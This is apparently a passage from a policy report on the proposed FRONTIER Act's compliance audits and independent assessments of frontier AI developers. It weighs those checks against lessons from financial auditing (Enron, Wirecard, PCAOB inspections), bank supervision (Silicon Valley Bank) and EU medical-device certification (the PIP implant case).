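Elm would also have section 4 duties that don't depend on an outside examiner. Every three months, it would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It would also renew its registration once a year and publish a report on each new model. With four new models in a year, these duties would add nine documents, for a total of 21.

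The audit accounts for only two of these, so exempting Elm from it would do little to reduce the paperwork. The exemption would save a larger share of the staff's time than of the paperwork, because an auditor may need to go through a year of logs to write one report. But if Congress wants to reduce the burden on the largest developers, it would do better to simplify the exchange of replies and opinions that follows each assessment.

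### One licensed examiner, as in the June draft

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have avoided having two examiners by giving both jobs to an IVO. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the head of CAISI, the Commerce Department office that would have licensed IVOs, could have asked for extra reviews between the twice-yearly ones.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, calls the draft a dramatic expansion of Illinois's audit requirement. It would have added a judgement on adequacy to Illinois's compliance check and required audits twice as often.

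Between the June draft and the July text, the sponsors made the system much lighter for the middle tier and slightly heavier for the top. Birch, a middle-tier developer with $1 billion a year in revenue, would go from two combined reviews a year by a licensed body to one compliance audit by an unlicensed auditor. Elm, a top-tier developer, would go from two combined reviews to two assessments and one audit.

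A single examiner can connect findings that might otherwise be split between two. If an IVO knows that staff at Elm have skipped a weapons test twice, it should trust the team's other promises less when it judges the safeguards. With one examiner, it would also be clear whom to blame for missing a problem.

Under the June draft, only IVOs could do the work, so no outside check could have started until CAISI had licensed one. Licensed experts would also have spent part of their time comparing dates in records, which a less specialised auditor can do. And with no other outsider looking at the company, a careless IVO's mistakes would have been harder to notice.

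Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and holding both companies and their verifiers to it. That describes section 5 fairly, but a compliance auditor applies a different standard, which the developer mostly writes itself. Somebody has to check compliance under either design, because a good framework does nothing if the company ignores it. That is the reply to supporters of a single standard, who might regard the audit as a distraction.

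### Should the largest developers keep both?

King argues that checking whether a company followed its framework is much easier than deciding whether the framework reduces risk enough, so it makes sense to reserve the harder job for the largest developers. In King's analogy, a professor can see at a glance whether a student's essay answers the question, but judging its arguments takes more work.

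The analogy works less well as an argument for two examiners. A professor who has studied the essay's arguments already knows whether it answered the question, so a second reader would add nothing. If auditing an AI company were like grading an essay, an IVO's report would make the compliance audit redundant.

The evidence of compliance is spread across deployment logs, test records and meeting minutes. A specialist in pathogens could study a developer's framework for weeks without learning that engineers had skipped a test on two minor updates. Finding such gaps takes patient work with records, which is a different skill from designing attacks on a model. The compliance audit and the independent assessment address separate questions and may well need different people, but those people could work for one firm.

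The case for separate firms depends on how often the second would catch what the first missed. Suppose the auditor misses 30% of serious breaches of a framework and the IVO misses 40%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 12% of breaches. But they rely on the same company's records and interview the same staff, so both would probably miss a breach that left no trace in the logs. If the IVO missed 80% of the breaches that the auditor had missed, adding it would reduce the share of undetected breaches from 30% to 24%, which is worth something but much less than a reduction to 12%.

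The benefit is larger if the examiners use different evidence. An IVO that tests the model directly may discover that a filter is off even though it is on in the records, while an auditor who compares the digital fingerprints of models may find that Elm gave the IVO a safer version than the one its customers use. Section 4(c) of the bill makes this kind of comparison possible by giving the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, including the IVO's assessment reports. The IVO can ask for the full audit report if it reasonably needs it. But neither examiner has to read the other's work or explain a disagreement, and the Under Secretary should require them to do both.

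A yearly audit would also create the same kind of public record for the middle and top tiers. A customer could compare Birch with Elm, or see whether Elm had the same problem two years running. If only the middle tier had to publish compliance audits, the public record would be clearest for the companies whose models probably matter less. Redactions may make the reports hard to compare, but a consistent list of material deviations would still be useful.

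An auditor's fee would be tiny compared with what any top-tier company spends on AI, although cost is the most obvious objection to requiring both checks. Safety testers' time is scarcer than money, and they would have to answer similar questions from two firms. A shared file of test records and release dates would reduce the repetition, and the Under Secretary could set a common format for it. But if the two firms conducted every interview together, some of the benefit of having two would be lost.

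The shortage of experts is a better objection. Both kinds of firm can use people who understand the safety of frontier models, and an expert who spends a month on an audit can't spend it testing safeguards for an IVO. But a compliance audit needs fewer of these experts than an assessment does, and exempting roughly five companies from the audit would free up few of them. If the shortage proved severe enough to delay assessments, it would be reasonable to let IVOs do the compliance work too and publish a separate conclusion on it.

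Two examiners can also leave a gap between their checks. The auditor might check that Elm installed a filter and assume the IVO has tested it, while the IVO tests a filter that Elm supplied and assumes the auditor has confirmed that customers use the same one. Even if both did their jobs reasonably well, nobody would have checked whether the filter the IVO tested is the one Elm installed. Banks, which answer to both outside auditors and government supervisors, have the same problem of dividing responsibility. Under the FRONTIER Act, the simplest solution would be for each report to list what the examiner checked itself and what it took from the other examiner.

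Elm could also use the easier check to distract from the harder one. It might advertise that it had "passed its independent audit" in the same month that its IVO found its safeguards inadequate. Both reports would be public in redacted form, but few customers would read the IVO's. The Under Secretary could reduce the confusion by requiring every audit summary to explain that the auditor did not judge whether the framework was adequate, and to link to the latest assessment.

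On balance, the largest developers should face both checks, and different firms should do them for the first few years. The extra cost is small for companies of this size, the audit can start before any IVO exists, and nobody yet knows how reliable IVOs will be. The case for a separate auditor would weaken if several IVOs built good records and published full findings on compliance. The yearly report to Congress on IVOs would cover their number, capacity and independence, which would help legislators decide when to combine the two checks.

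### Would Illinois's audit survive?

A developer could face a third check if Illinois kept its own compulsory audit alongside the federal ones. But section 9 of the July text bans "new substantive obligations" for developers on certain subjects. Illinois's audit clearly concerns one of those subjects, and none of the section's exceptions seems to exempt it. The exceptions cover such things as generally applicable laws, rules for users of AI, the protection of minors, and a state's own purchases.

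The outcome therefore depends on the word "new", which the bill doesn't define. It could refer to obligations in laws that states pass after the federal one. King seems to read it this way when he writes that the federal framework would take precedence over "new state laws". On this reading, Illinois could keep its audit because SB 315 is already law. But a developer could still argue that the audit was new if the federal law took effect before 1 January 2028, when the Illinois duty first applies.

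It could also mean any obligation beyond those in the federal law, whatever its date. The official summary supports this reading because it lists the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets. All three were already law when the sponsors introduced the bill, so a clause limited to later laws would affect none of them. The sponsors probably intended this reading, but a court would give more weight to the statute's wording than to a summary from one sponsor's office.

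Under the second reading, an Illinois audit of whether a developer followed its framework would arguably add nothing new, since the federal law would require the same thing. Illinois might then keep that part of its audit but lose the part that checks other legal duties, such as the duty to cover every subject the state requires in the framework. Congress could avoid this argument by stating whether the clause applies to laws already in force.

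| Company | July text, if only later state laws are void | July text, if existing state laws are void too | Federal floor, if Illinois's audit counts as more protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with $10 billion in yearly sales and one $300 million frontier model | Illinois audit | No compulsory check | Illinois audit |
| Birch | Federal and Illinois audits | Federal audit | Federal and Illinois audits |
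| Elm | Both audits and an IVO | Federal audit and an IVO | Both audits and an IVO |

The broader reading would leave the retailer with neither a state nor a federal audit, because section 9 protects any company that builds an AI model, including companies that the federal audit doesn't cover. Limiting section 9 to companies that must undergo a federal audit would fix this problem.

Developers that qualify for the federal audit might also have a period without either a state or a federal audit. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the federal audit duty would begin two months after Illinois's would have. If it became law on 1 December 2027, the delay would be 11 months. Congress could let states enforce their audit requirements until the federal duty begins.

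The June draft would have treated Illinois differently. Trahan's office said the draft "federalized" the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that critics saw little difference between federalizing the laws and eliminating them. But "federalized" was a fairly accurate description for the audit, since companies above the same revenue threshold would have faced a more demanding federal review instead. Under the broader reading of the July text, a narrower audit would replace Birch's Illinois audit.

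Preemption has shaped how experts judge the whole package. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. Bullock later called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (quoted in King). By then the sponsors had narrowed the preemption, but they had also changed much else.

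Under the November federal floor that Broadband Breakfast describes, Illinois's audit would survive if it counted as more protective than the federal one. The state audit has a wider scope, but the federal audit has clearer rules on access and much larger penalties. If officials compared the two laws as a whole, they might find Illinois's weaker because it lacks an adequacy assessment, and the state would then lose its broader audit.

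Comparing individual requirements would be better. Illinois could then keep its wider scope, and the federal rules on access and penalties would apply to the federal audit. Elm could probably hire one auditor for both. An auditor who had checked everything Illinois requires would already have checked whether Elm followed its framework, so most of the extra work would be writing a second report.

Keith reports a related disagreement at the December panel in Washington. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. Under that doctrine, federal law overrides a state rule mainly when a company can't obey both. Illinois's audit requirement would almost certainly survive that test, because a company can undergo two audits.

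Matt Schruers, speaking for the technology industry, wanted a consistent national standard and warned that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most. That is a reasonable concern about state AI laws in general, but a weak objection to an audit that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The concern would be stronger if many states wrote audit rules with different scopes and deadlines. Congress could address that by requiring states to accept a single audit report covering all their requirements, while still letting them ask for more than the federal minimum.

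## What do company audits and bank supervision show?

Listed companies must have an outside audit every year, and government examiners also monitor large banks year-round. The audits resemble the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, and bank supervision is the closest equivalent to its adequacy assessment. Researchers have had decades to measure how well both work, and there have been some major failures.

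### What an auditor's opinion covers

A company's managers prepare its accounts. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under accounting rules set by an outside body. An error is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor. To set the threshold, many auditors start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of yearly profit before tax, which is $50 million at a company that earns $1 billion. Auditors test samples of transactions and aim for reasonable assurance, so accounts with a clean opinion may still contain a serious error.

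A company can lose money on everything it sells and still get a clean audit opinion, provided that its accounts show the losses. The auditor must consider whether there is substantial doubt about the company's survival over roughly the next year, but investors have to judge its strategy for themselves.

A compliance audit of an AI developer has the same limit. The developer also has more control over the standard than managers have over accounting rules, because it writes most of its own framework and can change it.

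### What changed after Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships to keep debts off its accounts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given those accounts clean opinions. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*, Demetrios Logothetis, who now heads the US audit regulator, blames Andersen's quality control. The firm's technical experts told the partner in charge the correct accounting, but the partner was able to ignore them because Andersen let whoever signed the opinion make the final decision. Birch, the invented developer, had much the same weakness, because its chief executive was able to release a model over its safety committee's objection.

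Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Managers must now report each year on whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. The auditor must also give its own opinion on those controls, except at smaller listed companies. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Before that, US audit firms had mostly reviewed each other.

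An auditor first asks whether a control would work if people followed it. Suppose a company requires a second employee to approve every payment above $100,000. The auditor checks that the second employee is independent of the first, then picks payments from across the year and looks for the approvals. If the control fails badly enough to leave a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts, the company has a "material weakness". One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on the controls, even if every figure in the accounts is correct.

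The FRONTIER Act requires a "detailed assessment" of a developer's internal controls but has no equivalent of accounting's "material weakness". An auditor could report that a developer ignores its safety committee without having to conclude that the controls had failed. Congress could adopt the accounting test almost unchanged. A developer's controls would fail if they left a reasonable possibility that it would release a model in serious breach of its framework.

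The exemption for small companies lets researchers study what happens when managers report on their companies' controls and no auditor checks those reports. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in later earnings because managers had not found or fixed weak controls. The second figure is much less certain than the first because it depends on an estimate of how many weaknesses went undisclosed. Still, managers probably find fewer faults in their own work than an outsider would.

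### How often do auditors fall short?

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors read the evidence behind a selection of each firm's audits. The most closely watched result is the share of those audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means inspectors judged that the firm signed its opinion on the accounts or the controls without enough evidence.

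The latest figures come from a staff report that the board published in October 2026, based on parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates:

| Auditors | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
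| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates don't mean that 23% of audited accounts were wrong. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts contain a material error. According to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the profession, only one of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. About 39 of the 312 had deficiencies, judging by the firms' individual results. Companies restate their accounts only after somebody discovers an error, so the true number of accounts with material errors may be higher, but most deficient audits probably didn't miss one.

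The rates also don't apply to audits in general. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

The improvement in 2025 is harder to interpret. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), the Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's own rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

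CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been about 17%. By the post's estimate, the odds of such a large fall happening by chance are 1 in 14,000. The board also dated the four firms' previous reports on the same day but spread the new ones over nine weeks. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, so the gap might mean that some of them persuaded the board to drop findings, though this is speculation by the post's own account.

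The calculation rules out luck only if inspectors chose similar audits in both years. They choose mostly by risk, so a change in how they choose could also produce a sharp fall. The pattern across firms is also inconclusive. Rates fell steeply at small US firms with little political influence, which suggests that the board wasn't just favouring the Big Four. But inspectors could have become more lenient with all US firms, and the rate rose slightly at foreign firms in the global networks.

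An outsider can't tell from these rates whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient. Officials would face the same problem if IVOs, the licensed bodies that would assess the largest AI developers, reported fewer inadequate safeguards each year.

### The audit board in 2026

Recent events at the board make suspicion of its inspectors easier to understand. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the board as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board and approves its budget, then removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) reports a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%, and a 52% cut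 in the chairman's pay.

Punishments have become rarer too. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that the board completed 28 actions over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. In August 2026 the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

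Logothetis, who took over as chairman in February 2026, wants inspectors to focus less on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. In a June speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argued that the board now draws conclusions about a whole firm from a small, non-statistical sample, with little direct testing of the firm's system. He promised that inspectors would still read individual files to check how that system works in practice. His argument is sound as long as they do, because Andersen had experts and procedures, and an inspector who looked only at how the firm was organised might have approved of it.

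The board has also relaxed its new quality control standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. The original version required firms with more than 100 listed clients to appoint at least one outsider to review how they judged their own quality control. *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (Ho, 2026) reports that the board dropped this requirement, partly because the firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could remove them. Investors' representatives wanted to keep it. George Botic, a board member, accepted the changes but doubted that cost was a serious obstacle for the five firms with more than 500 listed clients. The chairman's objection to a reviewer chosen and paid by the firm would apply equally to an IVO chosen and paid by a developer.

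The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be at least as exposed to politics as the audit board. The board gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on yearly votes in Congress. Even so, it lost most of its members and almost a tenth of its budget within about a year.

### Does inspecting auditors improve audits?

Most of the research covers years before these upheavals, and its findings are fairly favourable to inspection. The effect of inspection is hard to isolate because the PCAOB inspects nearly every auditor of US-listed companies, which leaves few uninspected ones for comparison. Phillip Lamoreaux found some abroad, where foreign companies listed in the US often use local auditors and some governments, including China's, long refused to let the board's inspectors in.

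*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported material weaknesses more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings manipulation. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the auditors open to inspection were better all along.

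Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox's *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) offers evidence that inspections made auditors more accurate as well as harsher. The study compared firms with each other, and each firm with itself over time, by how many faults inspectors found in their audits of internal controls. After inspectors reported more faults, firms gave more adverse opinions on controls. The additional adverse opinions went to clients whose accounts did turn out to contain errors, so the firms were not simply issuing undeserved warnings to please inspectors. They also charged higher fees, presumably because they were doing more work.

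Inspection may also drive bad auditors out. In an earlier paper, *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 act. The auditors that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the next auditor that the company might not survive.

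These studies measure signs of good auditing because nobody can directly observe how many frauds or errors an audit prevented. But they use different comparisons and their results are compatible, which is decent evidence that auditors work harder when somebody may check their work.

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, on compliance audits, doesn't provide for anyone to re-examine the audits. Re-examination has better research behind it than any other feature of financial auditing that the bill leaves out. It would also be cheap to add. If a dozen developers were audited each year, the Under Secretary would need only a small team to re-examine three of the audits, chosen at random.

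### A clean opinion on money that didn't exist

Inspection raises the average quality of audits, but a very bad audit can still get through. Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018. EY's German firm had audited it for about a decade and given clean opinions on its accounts for every year through 2018. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in trust accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later.

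A bank balance is among the easiest things for an auditor to check, because the auditor can write to the bank and ask it to confirm the amount. The *Financial Times* reported that for more than three years EY did not obtain this confirmation from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep large sums. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly looked after the money. When EY pressed for proof of the balances in the 2019 accounts, two Philippine banks replied that the papers documenting them were false.

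The *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning bets against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists. Later that year, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG as a second examiner, with a narrower brief to investigate the disputed business. In April 2020, two months before Wirecard collapsed, KPMG reported that it couldn't verify much of the revenue from that business because it had not received the necessary evidence. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

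An auditor of an AI developer should likewise get its evidence from the source. The auditor can itself take a model's digital fingerprint from the live servers instead of accepting a screenshot from the safety team. Often, though, there will be no equivalent of the bank, because the developer makes and keeps nearly all the records of its own tests. A cloud company that rents computers to the developer could confirm how much computing power a training run used, and an outside laboratory could confirm the results of tests it ran. A developer that owns its data centres and tests its own models has no such outside confirmation, so an auditor should be more suspicious of its records.

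### How banks combine the two layers

US banks have had both an outside auditor and a government examiner for decades. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, requires a yearly outside audit for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Banks with at least $5 billion also need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. Before January 2026, these thresholds were $500 million and $1 billion, respectively.

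Government examiners visit all insured banks, usually every 12 to 18 months. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, loans, management, earnings, ready cash, and exposure to market changes. Teams of examiners monitor the biggest banks continuously. The Federal Reserve's large-bank supervision covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. By law, stricter requirements apply automatically from $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve can apply them from $100 billion.

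Banking therefore applies the two layers in the opposite order from the FRONTIER Act. Every bank has an official who judges whether it is safe, and only banks above a certain size also need an outside auditor. Under the bill, only the very largest developers need to be judged on safety. No bank is in Birch's position of having an auditor but no examiner. Governments insist on examining small banks partly because they insure the deposits and so have a direct stake in every failure. The public has a similar stake in a mid-sized AI developer's mistakes, although no insurance fund pays for them.

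The law also requires a bank to give its auditor the latest examination report and lets examiners read the auditor's working papers. The FRONTIER Act mostly leaves it to examiners to initiate such sharing.

Adding an auditor's review seems to do some good even at banks that examiners already visit. In *How Does Internal Control Regulation Affect Financial Reporting?* (2010), Jennifer Altamuro and Anne Beatty compared banks above and below the original $500 million threshold, before and after Congress introduced reports on internal controls in the 1990s. At banks above the threshold, provisions for bad loans became better predictors of actual losses, and earnings became better predictors of future cash flows. The threshold applied to both listed and private banks, so changes in the stock market are unlikely to explain the improvement.

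### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

Examiners spend more time on riskier banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, avoids this problem by comparing similar banks across the 12 Federal Reserve districts. The largest banks in each district get extra attention from examiners, so a bank may get it in one district when a bank of the same size in another would not. The economists confirmed this difference from records of examiners' hours.

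The banks that got more attention made less risky loans, had steadier results, and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is encouraging for supporters of adequacy assessments, since the extra scrutiny seems to have reduced risk at little cost to the banks. But these results show the effect of adding supervision to banks that already had some, and the examiners had legal powers that an IVO would not have.

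*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, examines what happened when supervision suddenly weakened. In 1983 the regulator of savings and loan associations moved one of its district offices from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and most of the supervisory staff quit instead of moving. The rules in that district stayed the same, but far fewer people were left to enforce them. The district's associations grew faster and made riskier loans than similar associations elsewhere. Their profits rose at first, but later more of them failed, at greater cost.

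This is strong evidence that rules need examiners, because the office moved for reasons unrelated to how risky the associations were. It also shows how early results can mislead, since weaker supervision would have looked like a success for a few years.

Examiners can also disagree about the same bank. Federal and state examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the bank can't choose who comes next. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the two in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Both apply the same rules and the same five-point scale, but federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who tended to raise some of them again at the next visit. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

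State examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some of their agencies had fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. Honest examiners with a shared manual can therefore reach very different conclusions. IVOs would have no shared manual unless the Under Secretary wrote one, so their verdicts would probably differ more.

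Rotating IVOs could also reveal such differences, alongside any repeat assessments the Under Secretary ordered. The top tier would have about five developers, too few for the bank study's statistical analysis, but a large and persistent gap between two IVOs that took turns at the same developer would still be visible.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed despite having both layers of oversight. It served technology start-ups, whose deposits grew rapidly during the boom of 2020 and 2021. SVB's assets roughly tripled in two years, to more than $200 billion. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

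| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on how SVB plans for a shortage of cash |
| May 2022 | Examiners criticise the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | The Federal Reserve lowers SVB's rating, mainly because of its management |
| November 2022 | Examiners criticise the model SVB uses to measure its exposure to interest rates |
| 24 February 2023 | KPMG gives clean opinions on SVB's accounts and on its controls over financial reporting |
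| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw $42 billion in a day |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

KPMG's opinion on SVB's accounts may well have been correct, even though the bank was close to ruin. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to hold them until they mature. At the end of 2022, these bonds were worth about $15 billion less than SVB's balance sheet showed, and its shareholders' equity was about $16 billion. A note to the accounts disclosed the lower value, so a careful reader could see that the loss would wipe out nearly all the equity if SVB had to sell the bonds.

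KPMG's silence about whether SVB would survive the year is harder to defend. More than 90% of SVB's deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Under the rule on sharing examiners' reports, KPMG should also have been able to read the examiners' criticisms. An auditor that had given more weight to those criticisms might have added a warning, though KPMG has stood by its work and few people predicted how fast depositors would leave.

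The examiners had looked for the right problems and found many of them. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review, which Vice Chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, blamed SVB's managers first. It also concluded that examiners had not grasped how serious the weaknesses were or made SVB fix the ones they identified. They had kept rating its supply of ready cash as satisfactory. After the August downgrade, they began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement with SVB to fix its problems, but the bank failed before they finished it.

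Barr also blamed looser rules for mid-sized banks and a change in supervisory policy under his predecessor, after which staff felt they needed more proof before acting. Barr had an obvious reason to blame his predecessor, but the Government Accountability Office, which had no such reason, also found in April 2023 that regulators had spotted problems at SVB and had not escalated them in time.

SVB's examiners could compel action, which an IVO cannot, but they still moved too slowly. Their record suggests that the power in Trahan's November outline to order corrections would do little unless something forced officials to decide whether to use it.

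Banking law requires regulators to take certain steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. This automatic trigger didn't help at SVB, because the official measure of capital left out losses on the bank's bonds. An automatic trigger for AI developers would have the same weakness if it depended on a single number, such as a test score.

The audit board uses a deadline instead. When its inspectors criticise a firm's quality control, the board keeps the criticism secret for 12 months and can publish it only if the firm hasn't dealt with it to the board's satisfaction by then, as the PCAOB explains in its report on KPMG. The board published such criticisms from two older reports in September 2026. A similar rule would suit the exchange between a developer and its IVO. If a serious finding were still open after, say, 90 days, the Under Secretary would have to order a correction or publish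 the reasons for not ordering one.

### What carries over to AI developers

Company audits are a good guide to compliance audits because both compare records with a written standard. But accounting rules cover thousands of situations, and courts and regulators have argued for decades about what counts as material. The first auditors of AI developers will work from a framework that may be a few dozen pages long, with no settled view of which breaches matter. Their early reports will probably vary as much as the first audits of online platforms in the EU did.

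Accounting also produces many small mistakes, and people find them fairly quickly, such as when a customer disputes a bill or a bank balance doesn't match. The PCAOB has over 500 inspectors and can learn from the hundreds of audits they inspect each year. The top tier of AI developers would produce about ten IVO reports a year. If the true share of inadequate reports fell from 20% to 8%, as the Big Four's deficiency rate did, officials would need roughly 130 reports from before the change and 130 from after it to have a good chance of telling the improvement from luck. At ten reports a year, that would take 13 years before the change and 13 years after it.

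Examiners can get around this by counting smaller events. One developer may see thousands of attempts to get past a filter in a month and make dozens of release decisions in a year. These are enough to learn from if developers record them in the same way and examiners see all of them. They are weaker evidence about the rare disasters the bill is meant to prevent, just as a bank's record on small loans is weak evidence about whether its depositors will panic.

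Bank supervision is the better guide to adequacy assessments, but the differences matter more in this comparison. Bank examiners are public officials who can demand any record, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. An IVO would have good access but could only recommend changes, and it would depend on the company it assesses for its income, as a credit-rating agency depends on the companies whose bonds it rates. The favourable studies of supervision measure what officials with those powers achieved, so they are more direct evidence for closer public supervision of AI developers than for licensed private assessors.

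When a bank fails, the authorities can also repay depositors, because the loss is in money. Regulators closed SVB on a Friday and announced by Sunday that every depositor would be paid in full. If an IVO overlooks a weak filter and somebody uses the model to help make a pathogen, no official can reverse the harm in a few days. Bank examiners can reasonably give a bank several months to fix a problem that is unlikely to make it fail that year, but an assessor who finds a serious flaw in a model already on sale has a much weaker case for waiting.

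## What do product-safety regimes show about licensing private assessors?

Governments already rely on private assessors for products whose failure can kill people. In the EU, private companies decide whether a heart valve may go on sale. In the US, Boeing's own employees certify aircraft on the government's behalf, and private laboratories test electrical equipment for workplaces. All three resemble the FRONTIER Act's plan for licensed IVOs more closely than bank supervision does, because the assessors are not public officials.

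### How the EU certifies medical devices

EU law sorts medical devices into four classes, from class I for low-risk products such as sticking plasters to class III for the riskiest, such as heart valves and breast implants. The class depends on the product, so a small company that makes heart valves gets the same scrutiny as a large one. For anything riskier than class I, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are usually private companies, chosen and paid by the manufacturer, but a national authority has to designate and supervise them.

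A notified body does both jobs that the FRONTIER Act separates. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), it audits the manufacturer's quality management system, the written procedures by which the company designs, makes and tests its devices. It returns at least once every 12 months to check that the manufacturer still follows them. At least once every five years, it must also arrive unannounced and test samples, which it may buy on the open market. The same lead auditor should not normally visit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

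For class III devices, the notified body also assesses the technical file, which covers the design, test results and evidence from patients. Its reviewers judge whether the manufacturer has shown that the benefits justify the risks, much as an IVO would have to for an AI model. For class III implants, an EU expert panel can examine the notified body's conclusions and give its own opinion within 60 days.

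The notified body has power over the manufacturer. The manufacturer needs its approval for any change that could affect the safety of a class III device. If samples don't match the approved design, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, and without a certificate the manufacturer can't sell the device.

### The PIP breast-implant fraud

Many of these rules are a response to the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified both PIP's quality system and its design file, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. The file specified medical-grade silicone gel from an approved supplier, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

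French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*, though other estimates are nearer 300,000. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel.

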